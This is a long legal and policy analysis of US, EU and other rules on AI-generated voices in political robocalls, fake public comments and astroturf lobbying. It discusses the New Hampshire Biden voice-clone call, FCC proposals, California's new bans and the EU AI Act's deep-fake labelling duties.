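On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The message dismissed the primary as "malarkey", a word Biden often uses, and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Voters could vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

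Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, arranged the call. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the plan. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, and later said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

The FCC published its ruling on AI voices on February 8, less than three weeks after the call. It had already said in November 2023 that voice cloning seemed to fall under the TCPA. The ruling confirmed existing law and did not create a new offence.

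The penalties against Kramer and Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, relied mainly on other rules. The FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million and Lingo $2 million under laws on false caller IDs and robocall enforcement, according to Petro and Bartlett's *AI in Political Advertising*. Lingo had given the calls the highest level of caller-ID verification, which signals that a carrier knows its customer and that the customer may use the number. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to check its customers more carefully. The FCC finalized Kramer's $6 million fine the following month.

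New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 11 felony counts of voter suppression and all 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a candidate because his name wasn't on the ballot. The jury gave no reasons, so it is unclear which argument succeeded. The acquittal didn't cancel the FCC's fine, which Kramer had said he would not pay.

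The case is a poor guide to what would happen to the drinks group, because Kramer used a false caller ID and a president's voice. If the group phoned from its own number in an invented voice, the TCPA's consent rule would still apply, but the caller-ID law and a charge of impersonating a candidate would not.

### Is a live voice agent treated like a recording?

The FCC treats a voice agent that listens and replies as an artificial voice. Its ruling allows no exception for technology that "purport[s] to provide the equivalent of a live agent". The commission relied partly on an earlier decision that soundboard calls, in which a human operator listens to the customer and clicks to play recorded replies, aren't exempt. A law-firm analysis on JD Supra summarizes the test as whether a real person is speaking in real time.

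Under that test, a caller who has lost her voice to illness and types words for software to speak is using an artificial voice, even if she is calling a neighbour. The FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech and hearing disabilities in August 2024, but the rules still don't contain one. It is unclear how the test applies to a paid caller who speaks in his own words while software changes his accent or how old he sounds.

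District courts hearing enforcement cases, including private suits, no longer have to follow the FCC's answer. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025), a dispute about unwanted faxes, lower courts had treated an FCC interpretation of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that district courts must interpret the Act themselves in such cases, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Judges have since disagreed about whether text messages count as calls under the Act's do-not-call provisions, although the FCC had long said that they do.

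A campaign sued over its voice agent could therefore argue that the FCC got the law wrong, but that argument looks weak for mobile phones. The Act covers any call "using" an artificial voice, and synthesised speech fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" whether or not the software also listens. The FCC's ruling cites a 2023 appeals court decision that described an artificial voice in similar terms.

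A defendant has a slightly stronger argument if the call went to a landline, because the Act's landline provision covers using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". A campaign could say that it was holding a conversation instead, though a court might well answer that a conversation written to defeat a bottle bill still delivers a message.

*McLaughlin* matters less when the FCC grants an exemption. Congress expressly gave the FCC power to exempt certain calls, so a court has more reason to accept an exemption than to accept the FCC's interpretation of the law, as long as the FCC stays within that power.

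### The AI announcement that never became a rule

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use AI-generated voices to disclose this at the start of each call. Its proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would also have required callers to tell people, when asking for consent, that they might receive AI-generated calls. The FCC asked whether a special tone could replace a spoken announcement, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones.

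AARP, which represents older Americans, supported disclosure because it would make people more alert to scams, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. The political consultants' association objected that the rule was overly broad and that adding another layer of disclaimers would be costly (AAPC, 2024). The first objection has some merit, since the proposed definition included any tool that used "computational technology" to produce a voice or text. The announcement itself would add little time to a call, as "This call uses an AI-generated voice" takes about three seconds to say. The bigger problem for callers is probably that people hang up, as some did in the sales experiment described earlier.

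EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted to require disclosure only for calls that are interactive or that clone someone's voice to misrepresent the caller. This would have exempted many harmless messages, such as a synthetic voice announcing a school closure, but also a recorded call from the invented bus driver, because that call isn't interactive and doesn't clone anyone's voice.

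The FCC has not adopted the proposal. As of July 20, 2026, its calling rules do not include the proposed definition of an AI-generated call or the proposed announcement requirement.

Two bills in Congress would have required something similar. Petro and Bartlett describe the QUIET Act, which would have required anyone making a robocall with a human-sounding AI voice to disclose the AI at the start, and the R U REAL Act, which would have added AI disclosure to the FTC's telemarketing rules. The QUIET Act would have covered the drinks group's calls, but the R U REAL Act would not, because telemarketing means selling. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representative Eric Sorensen of Illinois reintroduced the QUIET Act the next month, and it has not become law.

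### Should political callers be exempt from the consent rule?

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth asked the FCC to let any caller make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without prior consent. The request expressly includes AI-generated voices, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to landline calls. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists these as a limit of three calls per caller in any 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list. None of these conditions would require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated.

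Club for Growth argues that the current rules chill political speech. It also says AI callers could speak to voters in more languages and make polls more accurate by reaching more people. The language argument is fairly strong because a small campaign that can't afford callers who speak Vietnamese or Somali could use a voice agent that does. According to ABC News, the group's president, David McIntosh, thinks political conversations deserve at least as much constitutional protection as notices about parcels.

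His comparison refers to the FCC's existing exemptions for delivery companies, banks and healthcare providers, which are much narrower than he implies. A bank may call only a number its customer provided, and only about urgent matters such as suspected fraud. A delivery notice must generally last a minute or less. Neither may contain marketing. The petition, by contrast, would let organisations call strangers to persuade them.

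In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the consultants argued before the Supreme Court that the ban on automated calls to mobiles was unconstitutional because it exempted calls collecting government debts but not political calls. The Court agreed that the exemption favoured one kind of speech over another, but it struck down only the exemption and left the ban in place for everyone.

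Opponents doubt that the proposed limits would protect people, because the limits apply to each caller separately. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, points to the many campaigns, political committees and nonprofits that could each call up to the limit. If twenty groups called about one race, a voter could lawfully receive 60 calls in a month, and opting out of one group's calls would generally not stop the others.

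Opt-outs can also be slow to take effect. Under the landline rules, a caller must honour a request within a reasonable time of no more than ten business days. A voter who opted out on October 20, 2026 could have kept getting calls until election day, November 3.

These conditions may not last. In October 2025 the FCC proposed deleting its rules on automated opt-outs and do-not-call lists, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Notice of Ex Parte* (2025). The rules were still in force in July 2026. The TCPA requires any exemption for calls to mobile phones to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often, but it does not list an opt-out among those requirements.

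Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that an exemption would weaken a major deterrent, although other laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. The New Hampshire call, which Gomez has also cited, is weak evidence for keeping the consent rule, because Kramer ignored that rule and an exemption would not have legalised his false caller ID. The better argument is that the rule restrains organisations that obey the law, which could make far more calls than he did.

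EPIC also objected that there is no workable definition. The drinks group's call about a bottle bill shows the difficulty, because it concerns legislation but the group's members' profits depend on the result. The group would call this political speech, while an opponent might call it commercial lobbying.

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FCC appears to have made no decision since, although the Associated Press had reported that a ruling could come as early as late October. EPIC was still urging the FCC to reject the petition on October 30, and the consent rule was unchanged when the midterms took place on November 3. The petition could still affect later elections because the request, as the FCC described it, has no end date.

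### Do state bot laws cover political calls?

Several states require bots to identify themselves in some situations. Hardly any of these laws cover a voice agent that phones people about politics.

| Law | What it requires | Spoken telephone calls | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, SB 1001 (2018) | No using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity and its message, unless it discloses that it is a bot | No, online only | Only to influence a vote in an election |
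| California's robocall law, as AB 2905 amended it (2024) | A human must introduce a recorded call, ask for consent and disclose any AI voice | Yes, if the message is prerecorded | Yes, with no general exception for campaigns |
| Utah's AI law (2024, amended 2025) | A business must disclose AI if a consumer clearly asks | Yes | No, consumer transactions only |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | A business must disclose AI if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a human | Yes | No, trade and commerce only |
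| New York's and California's companion chatbot laws (2025) | Services that simulate an ongoing relationship must disclose AI | Yes, if the companion speaks | Only if a companion engages in it |

SB 1001 is the best known and most explicitly political of these laws, but it applies only to automated accounts on public websites and apps, and only when there is intent to mislead. Even online, it would not cover an invented shopkeeper who urges people to write to a legislator about a bottle bill, because its political provision covers votes in elections, not a legislature's vote on a bill.

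AB 2905 comes closest to what the FCC proposed. Before a recording plays, a live human must say who is calling, ask whether the recipient is willing to hear it, and disclose whether the voice is AI-generated. Having a person introduce every call removes most of the savings from automation. But the law was written for prerecorded messages, and a voice agent composes each reply during the call, so its operator could argue that nothing was prerecorded.

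Maine's chatbot law and Utah's AI law cover AI voices that sell products, but not those used for political advocacy. Maine's definition of a chatbot includes spoken conversation, so a voice agent selling lemonade there must make clear that it isn't human if customers could be fooled. The law wouldn't apply if the same agent were urging people to oppose a bottle deposit. In Utah, the agent must tell a customer that it isn't human if the customer clearly asks, but the state's AI law doesn't give voters the same right when an AI voice is campaigning.

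## What rules cover issue campaigns, lobbying and public comments?

US law rarely requires an issue campaign to tell listeners who is behind it, and no federal law specifically forbids a campaign to invent supporters. Lobbying laws mostly require reports to a government office, and few people read those reports. The law is stricter about messages that reach officials under false names. Two California laws due to take effect in January 2027 will also ban some kinds of invented support.

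### What federal lobbying law leaves out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to register with Congress and report quarterly on the issues they worked on and the money involved. The duty depends on "lobbying contacts", which the statute defines as spoken or written communications with certain federal officials on behalf of a client (text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site).

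Suppose the bottle deposit is a federal bill. The drinks group's lobbyist makes a lobbying contact when she phones a senator's office. If the group instead uses its forty invented voices to urge podcast listeners to phone the same office, no one makes a lobbying contact, because the definition on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page excludes material "distributed and made available to the public". The Lobbying Disclosure Act also excludes written comments in a public proceeding, so mass comments to a federal regulator don't count either.

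Urging the public to contact officials is called grassroots lobbying, whether or not the resulting support is genuine. The Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises Congress, explained that grassroots lobbying does not by itself trigger registration. A group that also employs lobbyists must report work that supports the lobbyists' contacts with officials, but it doesn't have to file its ads or scripts. Some organisations choose to report under tax-law definitions of lobbying, which can cover appeals to the public, but the report gives only total spending.

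Congress considered closing this gap in 2007. The Senate's original ethics bill would have required a firm to register if clients paid it $25,000 or more in a quarter to stimulate grassroots lobbying. The law Congress passed left out this requirement, according to Maskell (2008) in *Grassroots Lobbying*.

### What state reports reveal

Many states go further. The economist Jeffrey Milyo counted 36 in 2010 whose lobbying laws covered at least some grassroots campaigns. Washington State requires sponsors of campaigns above a set size to register and list their organisers, their larger contributors and the legislation they want to influence. New York counts a message as lobbying if it takes a position on a specific government action and asks the public to contact officials, and it requires registration starting at $5,000 of lobbying a year. California requires a report from anyone who spends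 $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulations, including by urging others to contact officials.

Legislators set these thresholds when persuasion was expensive. Shankaran estimated that a human caller costs $7 to $12 per call, so a sponsor using human callers reaches California's $5,000 quarterly threshold after roughly 420 to 710 calls. A voice agent costs $0.40 per call and can make almost 12,500 calls in a quarter before the state requires a report. Recording forty invented voices costs so little that only the agency's fee or paid placement is likely to bring the drinks group over the threshold.

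A report also goes to a state office rather than appearing in the message. A listener who hears the invented bus driver would have to suspect that the message had a sponsor, guess the sponsor's name and search the filings, which may not appear until after the vote.

Lobbying disclosures may show a payment but not its purpose. In the second quarter of 2026, the oil company Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group that was campaigning against a plan to phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found the payment in lobbying disclosures. She also reports that the council had paid a software company that uses AI, and that this company was the source of at least 85 letters to the regional air regulator that appeared to come from worried residents. The council did not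 answer questions about what Chevron's money was for. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, dates a batch of disputed Bay Area emails to 2025, so Chevron's payment may have come after the letters.

### When does a foreign sponsor have to label its message?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires a notice in the message itself. People who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual must generally register with the Justice Department. When they distribute material to two or more people, they must include a conspicuous statement naming the foreign client and noting that more information is on file with the department. A broadcast must open with this statement.

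If a foreign government were secretly paying for the bottle-deposit campaign, all forty recordings would therefore need a sponsor disclosure, although the agency could still present the bus driver as real. A foreign drinks company could probably avoid this disclosure. Agents of private foreign companies are often exempt from FARA if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires no notice to the public.

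Prosecutions are also unlikely in ordinary cases. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under FARA for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments.

### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

The largest known case of fake public comments predates modern AI. In 2017, the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and that the fakes came from both supporters and opponents of the repeal (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

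| Who submitted them | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a broadband-industry campaign | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, without consent |
| A 19-year-old Californian student | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. According to internal documents, it wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Pai already favoured repeal, so the comments may not have changed the outcome.

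The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. These companies were supposed to recruit supporters through ads and prizes such as gift cards, according to Insurance Journal (2023), but nearly all of them fabricated the responses. One claimed to have signed up 1.5 million people. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identifies it as LCX Digital and reports that the company copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records posted online. The company took most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC campaign.

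In 2021 three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and change how they ran advocacy campaigns. Three more companies settled in 2023 for $615,000, of which LCX and its principals owed $500,000. Together the settlements come to about 59 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments, while the industry had spent 49 cents on each. The 59-cent figure overstates the penalty because the settlements also covered fake messages in other campaigns. LCX had fabricated responses behind some 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal office that manages offshore energy.

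Broadband for America paid no penalty. James's office criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. One reason may be the number of firms between the companies and the fraud. In LCX's case, the industry group had hired a consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. A sponsor that buys 40,000 "supporters" through an agency could also claim not to know whether they exist.

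### Stolen names and invented people

The industry's contractors and the student both deceived the FCC, but different laws cover using real people's names and inventing people. James announced penalties only against lead generators.

| | A real person's name, used without consent | An invented person |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object | The person named | Nobody |
| Impersonation and identity-theft laws | Often apply | Usually don't apply |
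| Federal law on false statements to agencies | May apply | May apply |
| A confirmation email | Can expose the fake if it reaches the real person | The sponsor can control the address and reply "yes" |
| A check against address or voter records | The fake may pass | The fake should fail, unless the details match someone real |

California's online impersonation law requires an actual person and a purpose such as harming or defrauding someone. The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, has neither requirement. A prosecutor could argue that an invented nurse's comment to a federal agency is a materially false statement, but would have to prove that the sponsor made it knowingly and that it could have influenced a decision. In Congress, the law mostly covers only administrative business and investigations, so it would probably not cover a letter to a senator from an invented constituent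 about a bill.

### Did AI-written emails defeat an air-quality rule?

The best-known recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments.

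The emails came through CiviClick, which markets itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, names Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, as the campaign's organiser. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% sent a message, which could be a realistic response rate for a campaign about household costs.

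Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. Clevinger told Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, though it does offer clients tools for personalising messages. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts his denial.

The evidence that people's names were used without permission is stronger, but still thin. District staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent the email, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone who discovers a forged email has more reason to reply. Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

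Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the board might have rejected the rules anyway, because nearly 40 local governments also opposed them, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the district restricted gas appliances.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written to them, Takemura reports. Ten people named on emails in the Bay Area also denied sending them. In March 2026, 22 California officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the two California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

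### Voicemails from invented constituents

These cases all involve written messages. No case of synthetic voices posing as constituents in calls to US officials appears to have been publicly confirmed, although the technology would make such calls easy to organise. The drinks group, for example, could have its bus driver, nurse and shopkeeper leave voicemails at every legislator's office overnight.

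Telephone law would restrict this more than lobbying law does. The TCPA's consent rule for landlines covers homes, so calls to an ordinary office line generally don't need consent, but the caller must still identify itself at the start. If the bus driver's voicemail opened with "This is a message from Fair Drinks", the legislator's staff would know that he was not calling on his own behalf. A sponsor that left this out would break the rule, but staff would have no reason to complain unless they suspected that the voice was synthetic.

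If the agency instead cloned a real constituent's voice, it would also risk breaking impersonation laws, such as California's, which SB 1111 extends to some cloned voices.

### What must an agency do with 20,000 comments?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that proposes a regulation must generally let interested people comment, consider the relevant points and explain its final decision. It doesn't have to count comments as votes. Courts expect it to answer significant objections, and a well-supported objection deserves an answer however many people make it. If forty comments from fake shopkeepers raise the same point about storage costs, the agency should address that point once.

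Fake supporters can still influence a decision through their numbers, although in theory those numbers should not matter. Agencies and elected boards also care about how popular a decision will be, and large numbers of supporters can give them a reason to delay. Local boards often have more freedom than federal agencies to respond to public opinion, which makes them better targets.

The Act doesn't generally require agencies to verify who commenters are, and many accept anonymous comments. Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, uses a test intended to block automated submissions. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended letting people ask an agency to remove or anonymise comments falsely filed in their names. This helps people who have been impersonated but doesn't address comments filed under invented names.

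Screening comments by their wording is becoming less reliable. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that regulators uncovered bot comments in the 2017 FCC case only because hundreds of thousands were so similar. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a system could reject a comment from a real resident who used a chatbot to improve her English, and accept a fake comment that a person typed.

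Contacting commenters is a better test of consent, but South Coast would need to contact far more people than in its first attempt. To estimate the share of genuine emails to within 10 percentage points, the district would need about 96 replies from a random sample. At its response rate of 5 in 172, it would have to contact about 3,300 people, and those who reply might still differ from those who don't. The district is considering a secure comment portal, which could ask for confirmation before accepting a message. Confirmation would catch many forged names, but a sponsor could still create email accounts for invented people.

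### California's two new bans

California's AB 1736 comes closest to banning the drinks group's campaign as a whole. Since 1974 the state has barred lobbyists from creating "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" towards proposed state legislation or regulations. It also bars them from sending officials messages in the name of a fictitious person, or of a real person who has not consented. Lawmakers later extended the ban to lobbying firms, and AB 1736 amends it to cover organisations that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms (GovBuddy, *AB 1736*, 2026).

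The ban on creating a false appearance applies even if no one contacts an official. If the bottle deposit were a California bill and the drinks group employed a lobbyist, the group could break the ban just by releasing podcasts featuring forty invented opponents. Disclosing that the voices were AI-generated probably wouldn't prevent a violation, but clearly stating that the group had invented all the speakers probably would.

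Enforcement is weak. The state has brought only one case under these rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), an official analysis. In that case, the state fined a firm and a lobbyist a total of $2,000 in 2012 over a message on behalf of a coalition that did not exist. The law doesn't cover lobbying of local government, according to the same analysis, so it probably doesn't apply to campaigns aimed at regional air districts. It also doesn't clearly cover a sponsor with no lobbyist, or a software company that only supplies the messages.

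SB 1159 fills some of these gaps. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it bars anyone, not only lobbyists, from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person contacted or appeared before a government agency. The ban covers both invented people and real people who never made contact. But the provision sets no penalty of its own, and it applies only when AI is used. If Clevinger's denial is accurate, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails even if every name on them had been forged.

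The law lets people use AI to prepare their own comments, as long as they don't contact agencies far more often than an ordinary person would. It also lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that California requires AI providers to offer. Those tools cover images, video and audio, so they could help identify a synthetic voicemail but not an AI-written email.

Cities and counties supported SB 1159. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, argued that an earlier version would make participation harder and do little about fraud, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The committee then proposed the express protection for people's own use of AI and the ban on false representation, which address much of that objection.

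### Should firms that sell grassroots campaigns face special rules?

The main argument for regulating firms that sell grassroots support is that they know their clients and should know how they recruited each supporter, while the officials who receive the messages usually know neither. A law could require a firm to keep proof of each person's consent, name its client to the agency and let investigators inspect its records. This would make it harder for a sponsor to avoid responsibility by using a chain of contractors.

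The firms also have an incentive to cheat when they sell a guaranteed number of supporters, because if real recruits run short, inventing the rest is cheaper than finding them. James's investigators found that lead generators had committed fraud in nearly all the advocacy campaigns they examined. Those firms were already under investigation, so the finding doesn't show how common fraud is across the industry.

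Opponents can reply that organised citizens have always used scripts and paid help. Unions give members form letters, and charities pay for software that finds each supporter's representative. Some campaigns phone people who may agree with them and connect those who are willing to a legislator's office. A parent with two jobs may hold a firm opinion about a school closure but have no time to write a letter. Her message is just as sincere if a professional drafts it, and she may have lawful reasons to keep her name private.

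Registration could also burden small groups more than large ones. A national trade association can hire a lawyer to file its reports, while a neighbourhood group that spends $6,000 on leaflets may give up. To limit this problem, the 2007 Senate proposal set a $25,000 threshold and applied it to paid firms, not volunteers.

A consent rule would be easier to defend than a ban on scripts, because it requires only that each named supporter exists and agreed to the message. The recycling charity from the earlier example could keep its members' replies as proof of consent and let them use AI voices. The drinks group would have no reply from the bus driver unless its agency forged one. But consent records would not show an official that one organiser had prompted 200 sincere messages. To show that, the messages would also have to name the organiser.

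## What do the European Union and other countries require?

The European Union comes closer than the United States to making an issue campaign disclose both its AI voices and its sponsor. Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, covers disclosure of AI-generated content, and Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, covers disclosure of who is behind a political ad. China, India and South Korea also require AI labels, while the UK requires only the names of those behind some election material.

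### Article 50's duties for AI voices

Article 50 sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system for professional purposes. If an agency makes recordings with a speech company's software, the speech company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Three of the article's duties apply to synthetic voices. The others concern systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

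| Duty | Who bears it | What the listener receives | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | A notice by the start of the conversation | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | Nothing audible, but software can read the mark | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Disclose deep fakes | Deployer | A label people can notice without any tools | 2 August 2026 |

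The later date in the second row comes from a last-minute amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment gave extra time only for marking, and only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August, according to *Always read the label* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith.

Deployers also need not label deep fakes they generated before 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). If the drinks group's agency had made its forty recordings in July, it could still release them in the EU without an AI label. The Commission nevertheless encourages people to label old material.

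A sponsor that hires an agency may have no duty under Article 50, because the European Commission does not consider a company a deployer if it commissions an ad but has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI. The drinks group would probably be a deployer if it asked for forty AI voices, but probably not if it asked for "forty testimonials" and left the rest to the agency. Broadcasters and platforms that only distribute the recordings aren't deployers either.

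The guidelines apply the deployer's duties to foreign companies that expect people in the EU to hear their recordings, such as a company that posts a deep fake on the open internet. An American agency that uploads the bus driver's clip to a public podcast site could therefore have to label it under EU rules.

Violating Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, while a bottling company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Anyone can complain to the national authorities, so enforcement doesn't depend on a complaint from the politician whose voice was imitated. In practice, Reed Smith found in August that scrutiny of synthetic content came mainly from consumer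 and data protection authorities.

### Calls from a voice agent

In the EU, an AI that talks to voters by phone has to identify itself as AI even if the voter placed the call. The main US telephone law, by contrast, covers only outgoing calls.

For telephone calls, the European Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone isn't enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI if the person asks or seems confused about whether it is.

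Article 50 makes an exception when the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The guidelines limit this to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rule it out when the audience includes vulnerable people, such as elderly people who might not realise they are dealing with an AI. Campaigns phone voters of all ages, so a robotic voice like Ashley's would still need her opening announcement.

The guidelines also require an AI agent to disclose the person it is acting for. An AI voice would then have to identify its sponsor as well as disclose that it is AI, but the legal basis for this is weak. Article 50, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that they go further than the law.

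Even on the Commission's reading, the agent wouldn't have to disclose that it was trying to change the voter's mind. In the British experiment on an EU-style label, this information halved the chatbot's effect, while the AI label alone made almost no difference.

### Is an invented bus driver a deep fake?

The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A clone of a senator's voice clearly fits. On a literal reading, a recording of an invented bus driver needs no label because he does not exist. The Act's preamble supports that reading by referring to content that "appreciably" resembles existing persons.

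Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, warned that this reading could exclude synthetic media that show no identifiable person. He argued for interpreting the definition by the law's purpose, which would include them. Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, reached the same conclusion, partly because the definition also mentions "events", which suggests to her that lawmakers meant to cover complete fabrications. Otherwise, she argued, the law would miss a great deal of misleading content.

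Barata Mir (2025) takes a narrower approach in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology industry group CCIA. He accepts that a virtual person might count as a deep fake, but only if the content creates a risk of deception. His example of harmless content is an artificial landscape with children running around. On this approach, an invented announcer who reads the price of lemonade would probably need no label, but the bus driver would need one, because listeners would take him for a real opponent of the bottle bill.

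In July 2026, the European Commission chose a broad reading of "existing" that covers any simulated person who exists, could plausibly exist or could have existed. Its guidelines expressly include AI-generated personas and their voices. Under the guidelines, for example, a teleshopping video in which simulated consumers use a product is a deep fake that needs a standard label.

This interpretation serves the law's purpose, but it means the word "existing" mostly excludes only fantastical content, such as dragons and elephants driving cars. It also fits badly with another part of the guidelines, which tells deployers to compare the content with the person it simulates and look for distinctive features. A deployer can do this for a cloned senator but not for the bus driver, because there is no real person to use for the comparison.

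A company facing a fine could make both points in court. Its argument about the text would be strong, because a penalty should rest on clear wording. The authorities would have the better argument about purpose, because an invented pensioner can mislead the public as effectively as an imitation of a real one. The guidelines have not settled the matter even among lawyers. Reed Smith calls the Commission's concept surprisingly broad, yet in one passage makes the duty for synthetic voices depend on whether they resemble a real person. Until a court decides, labeling the voice is safest for an advertiser.

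Even under the broad reading, whether an AI voice is a deep fake depends on what listeners expect. AI voices for characters in an audiobook aren't deep fakes if nobody is deceived about the narrators. Producers of plainly creative or satirical works have a lighter duty and may disclose deep fakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Advertisers can seldom rely on this lighter duty. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* (2026) notes that purely commercial content doesn't qualify, and that an ad mixing information with creativity needs the standard label.

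Consent does not affect whether a recording is a deep fake, according to Reed Smith. An ad like Bobby Rush's, in which a politician approved the AI version of his own voice, would probably need a label in the EU.

### How should an audio label sound?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the most detailed answer. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it an adequate way to comply with the rules on marking and deep fakes. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026.

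Signatories start an audio deep fake with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. Where appropriate, they repeat it at regular intervals, and at least after interruptions such as ad breaks. If the listener's device has a screen, as a phone or a car often does, they add a visual label. The code's task force will also develop an audio version of the EU's AI icon.

Two of the code's options could make these labels less useful. The disclaimer can be in English even if the recording is in another language, so people listening to a Polish recording may not understand the disclaimer. A signatory can also use a distinctive sound instead of words if it explains what the sound means, for example through a public information campaign. Under the Commission's own guidelines, a sound alone is not enough for conversations with AI, and there is little reason to think radio listeners would understand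 it better.

A disclaimer at the start of a 30-second radio spot might not be enough. The guidelines call for later disclosures, where possible, when people are likely to miss the beginning, but don't specify how many.

Speech companies that sign the code also attach digitally signed data to each audio file and put an inaudible watermark in the sound. The watermark should survive being played aloud and re-recorded. Signatories are due to make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027, so that a journalist doesn't have to guess which company's tool to try.

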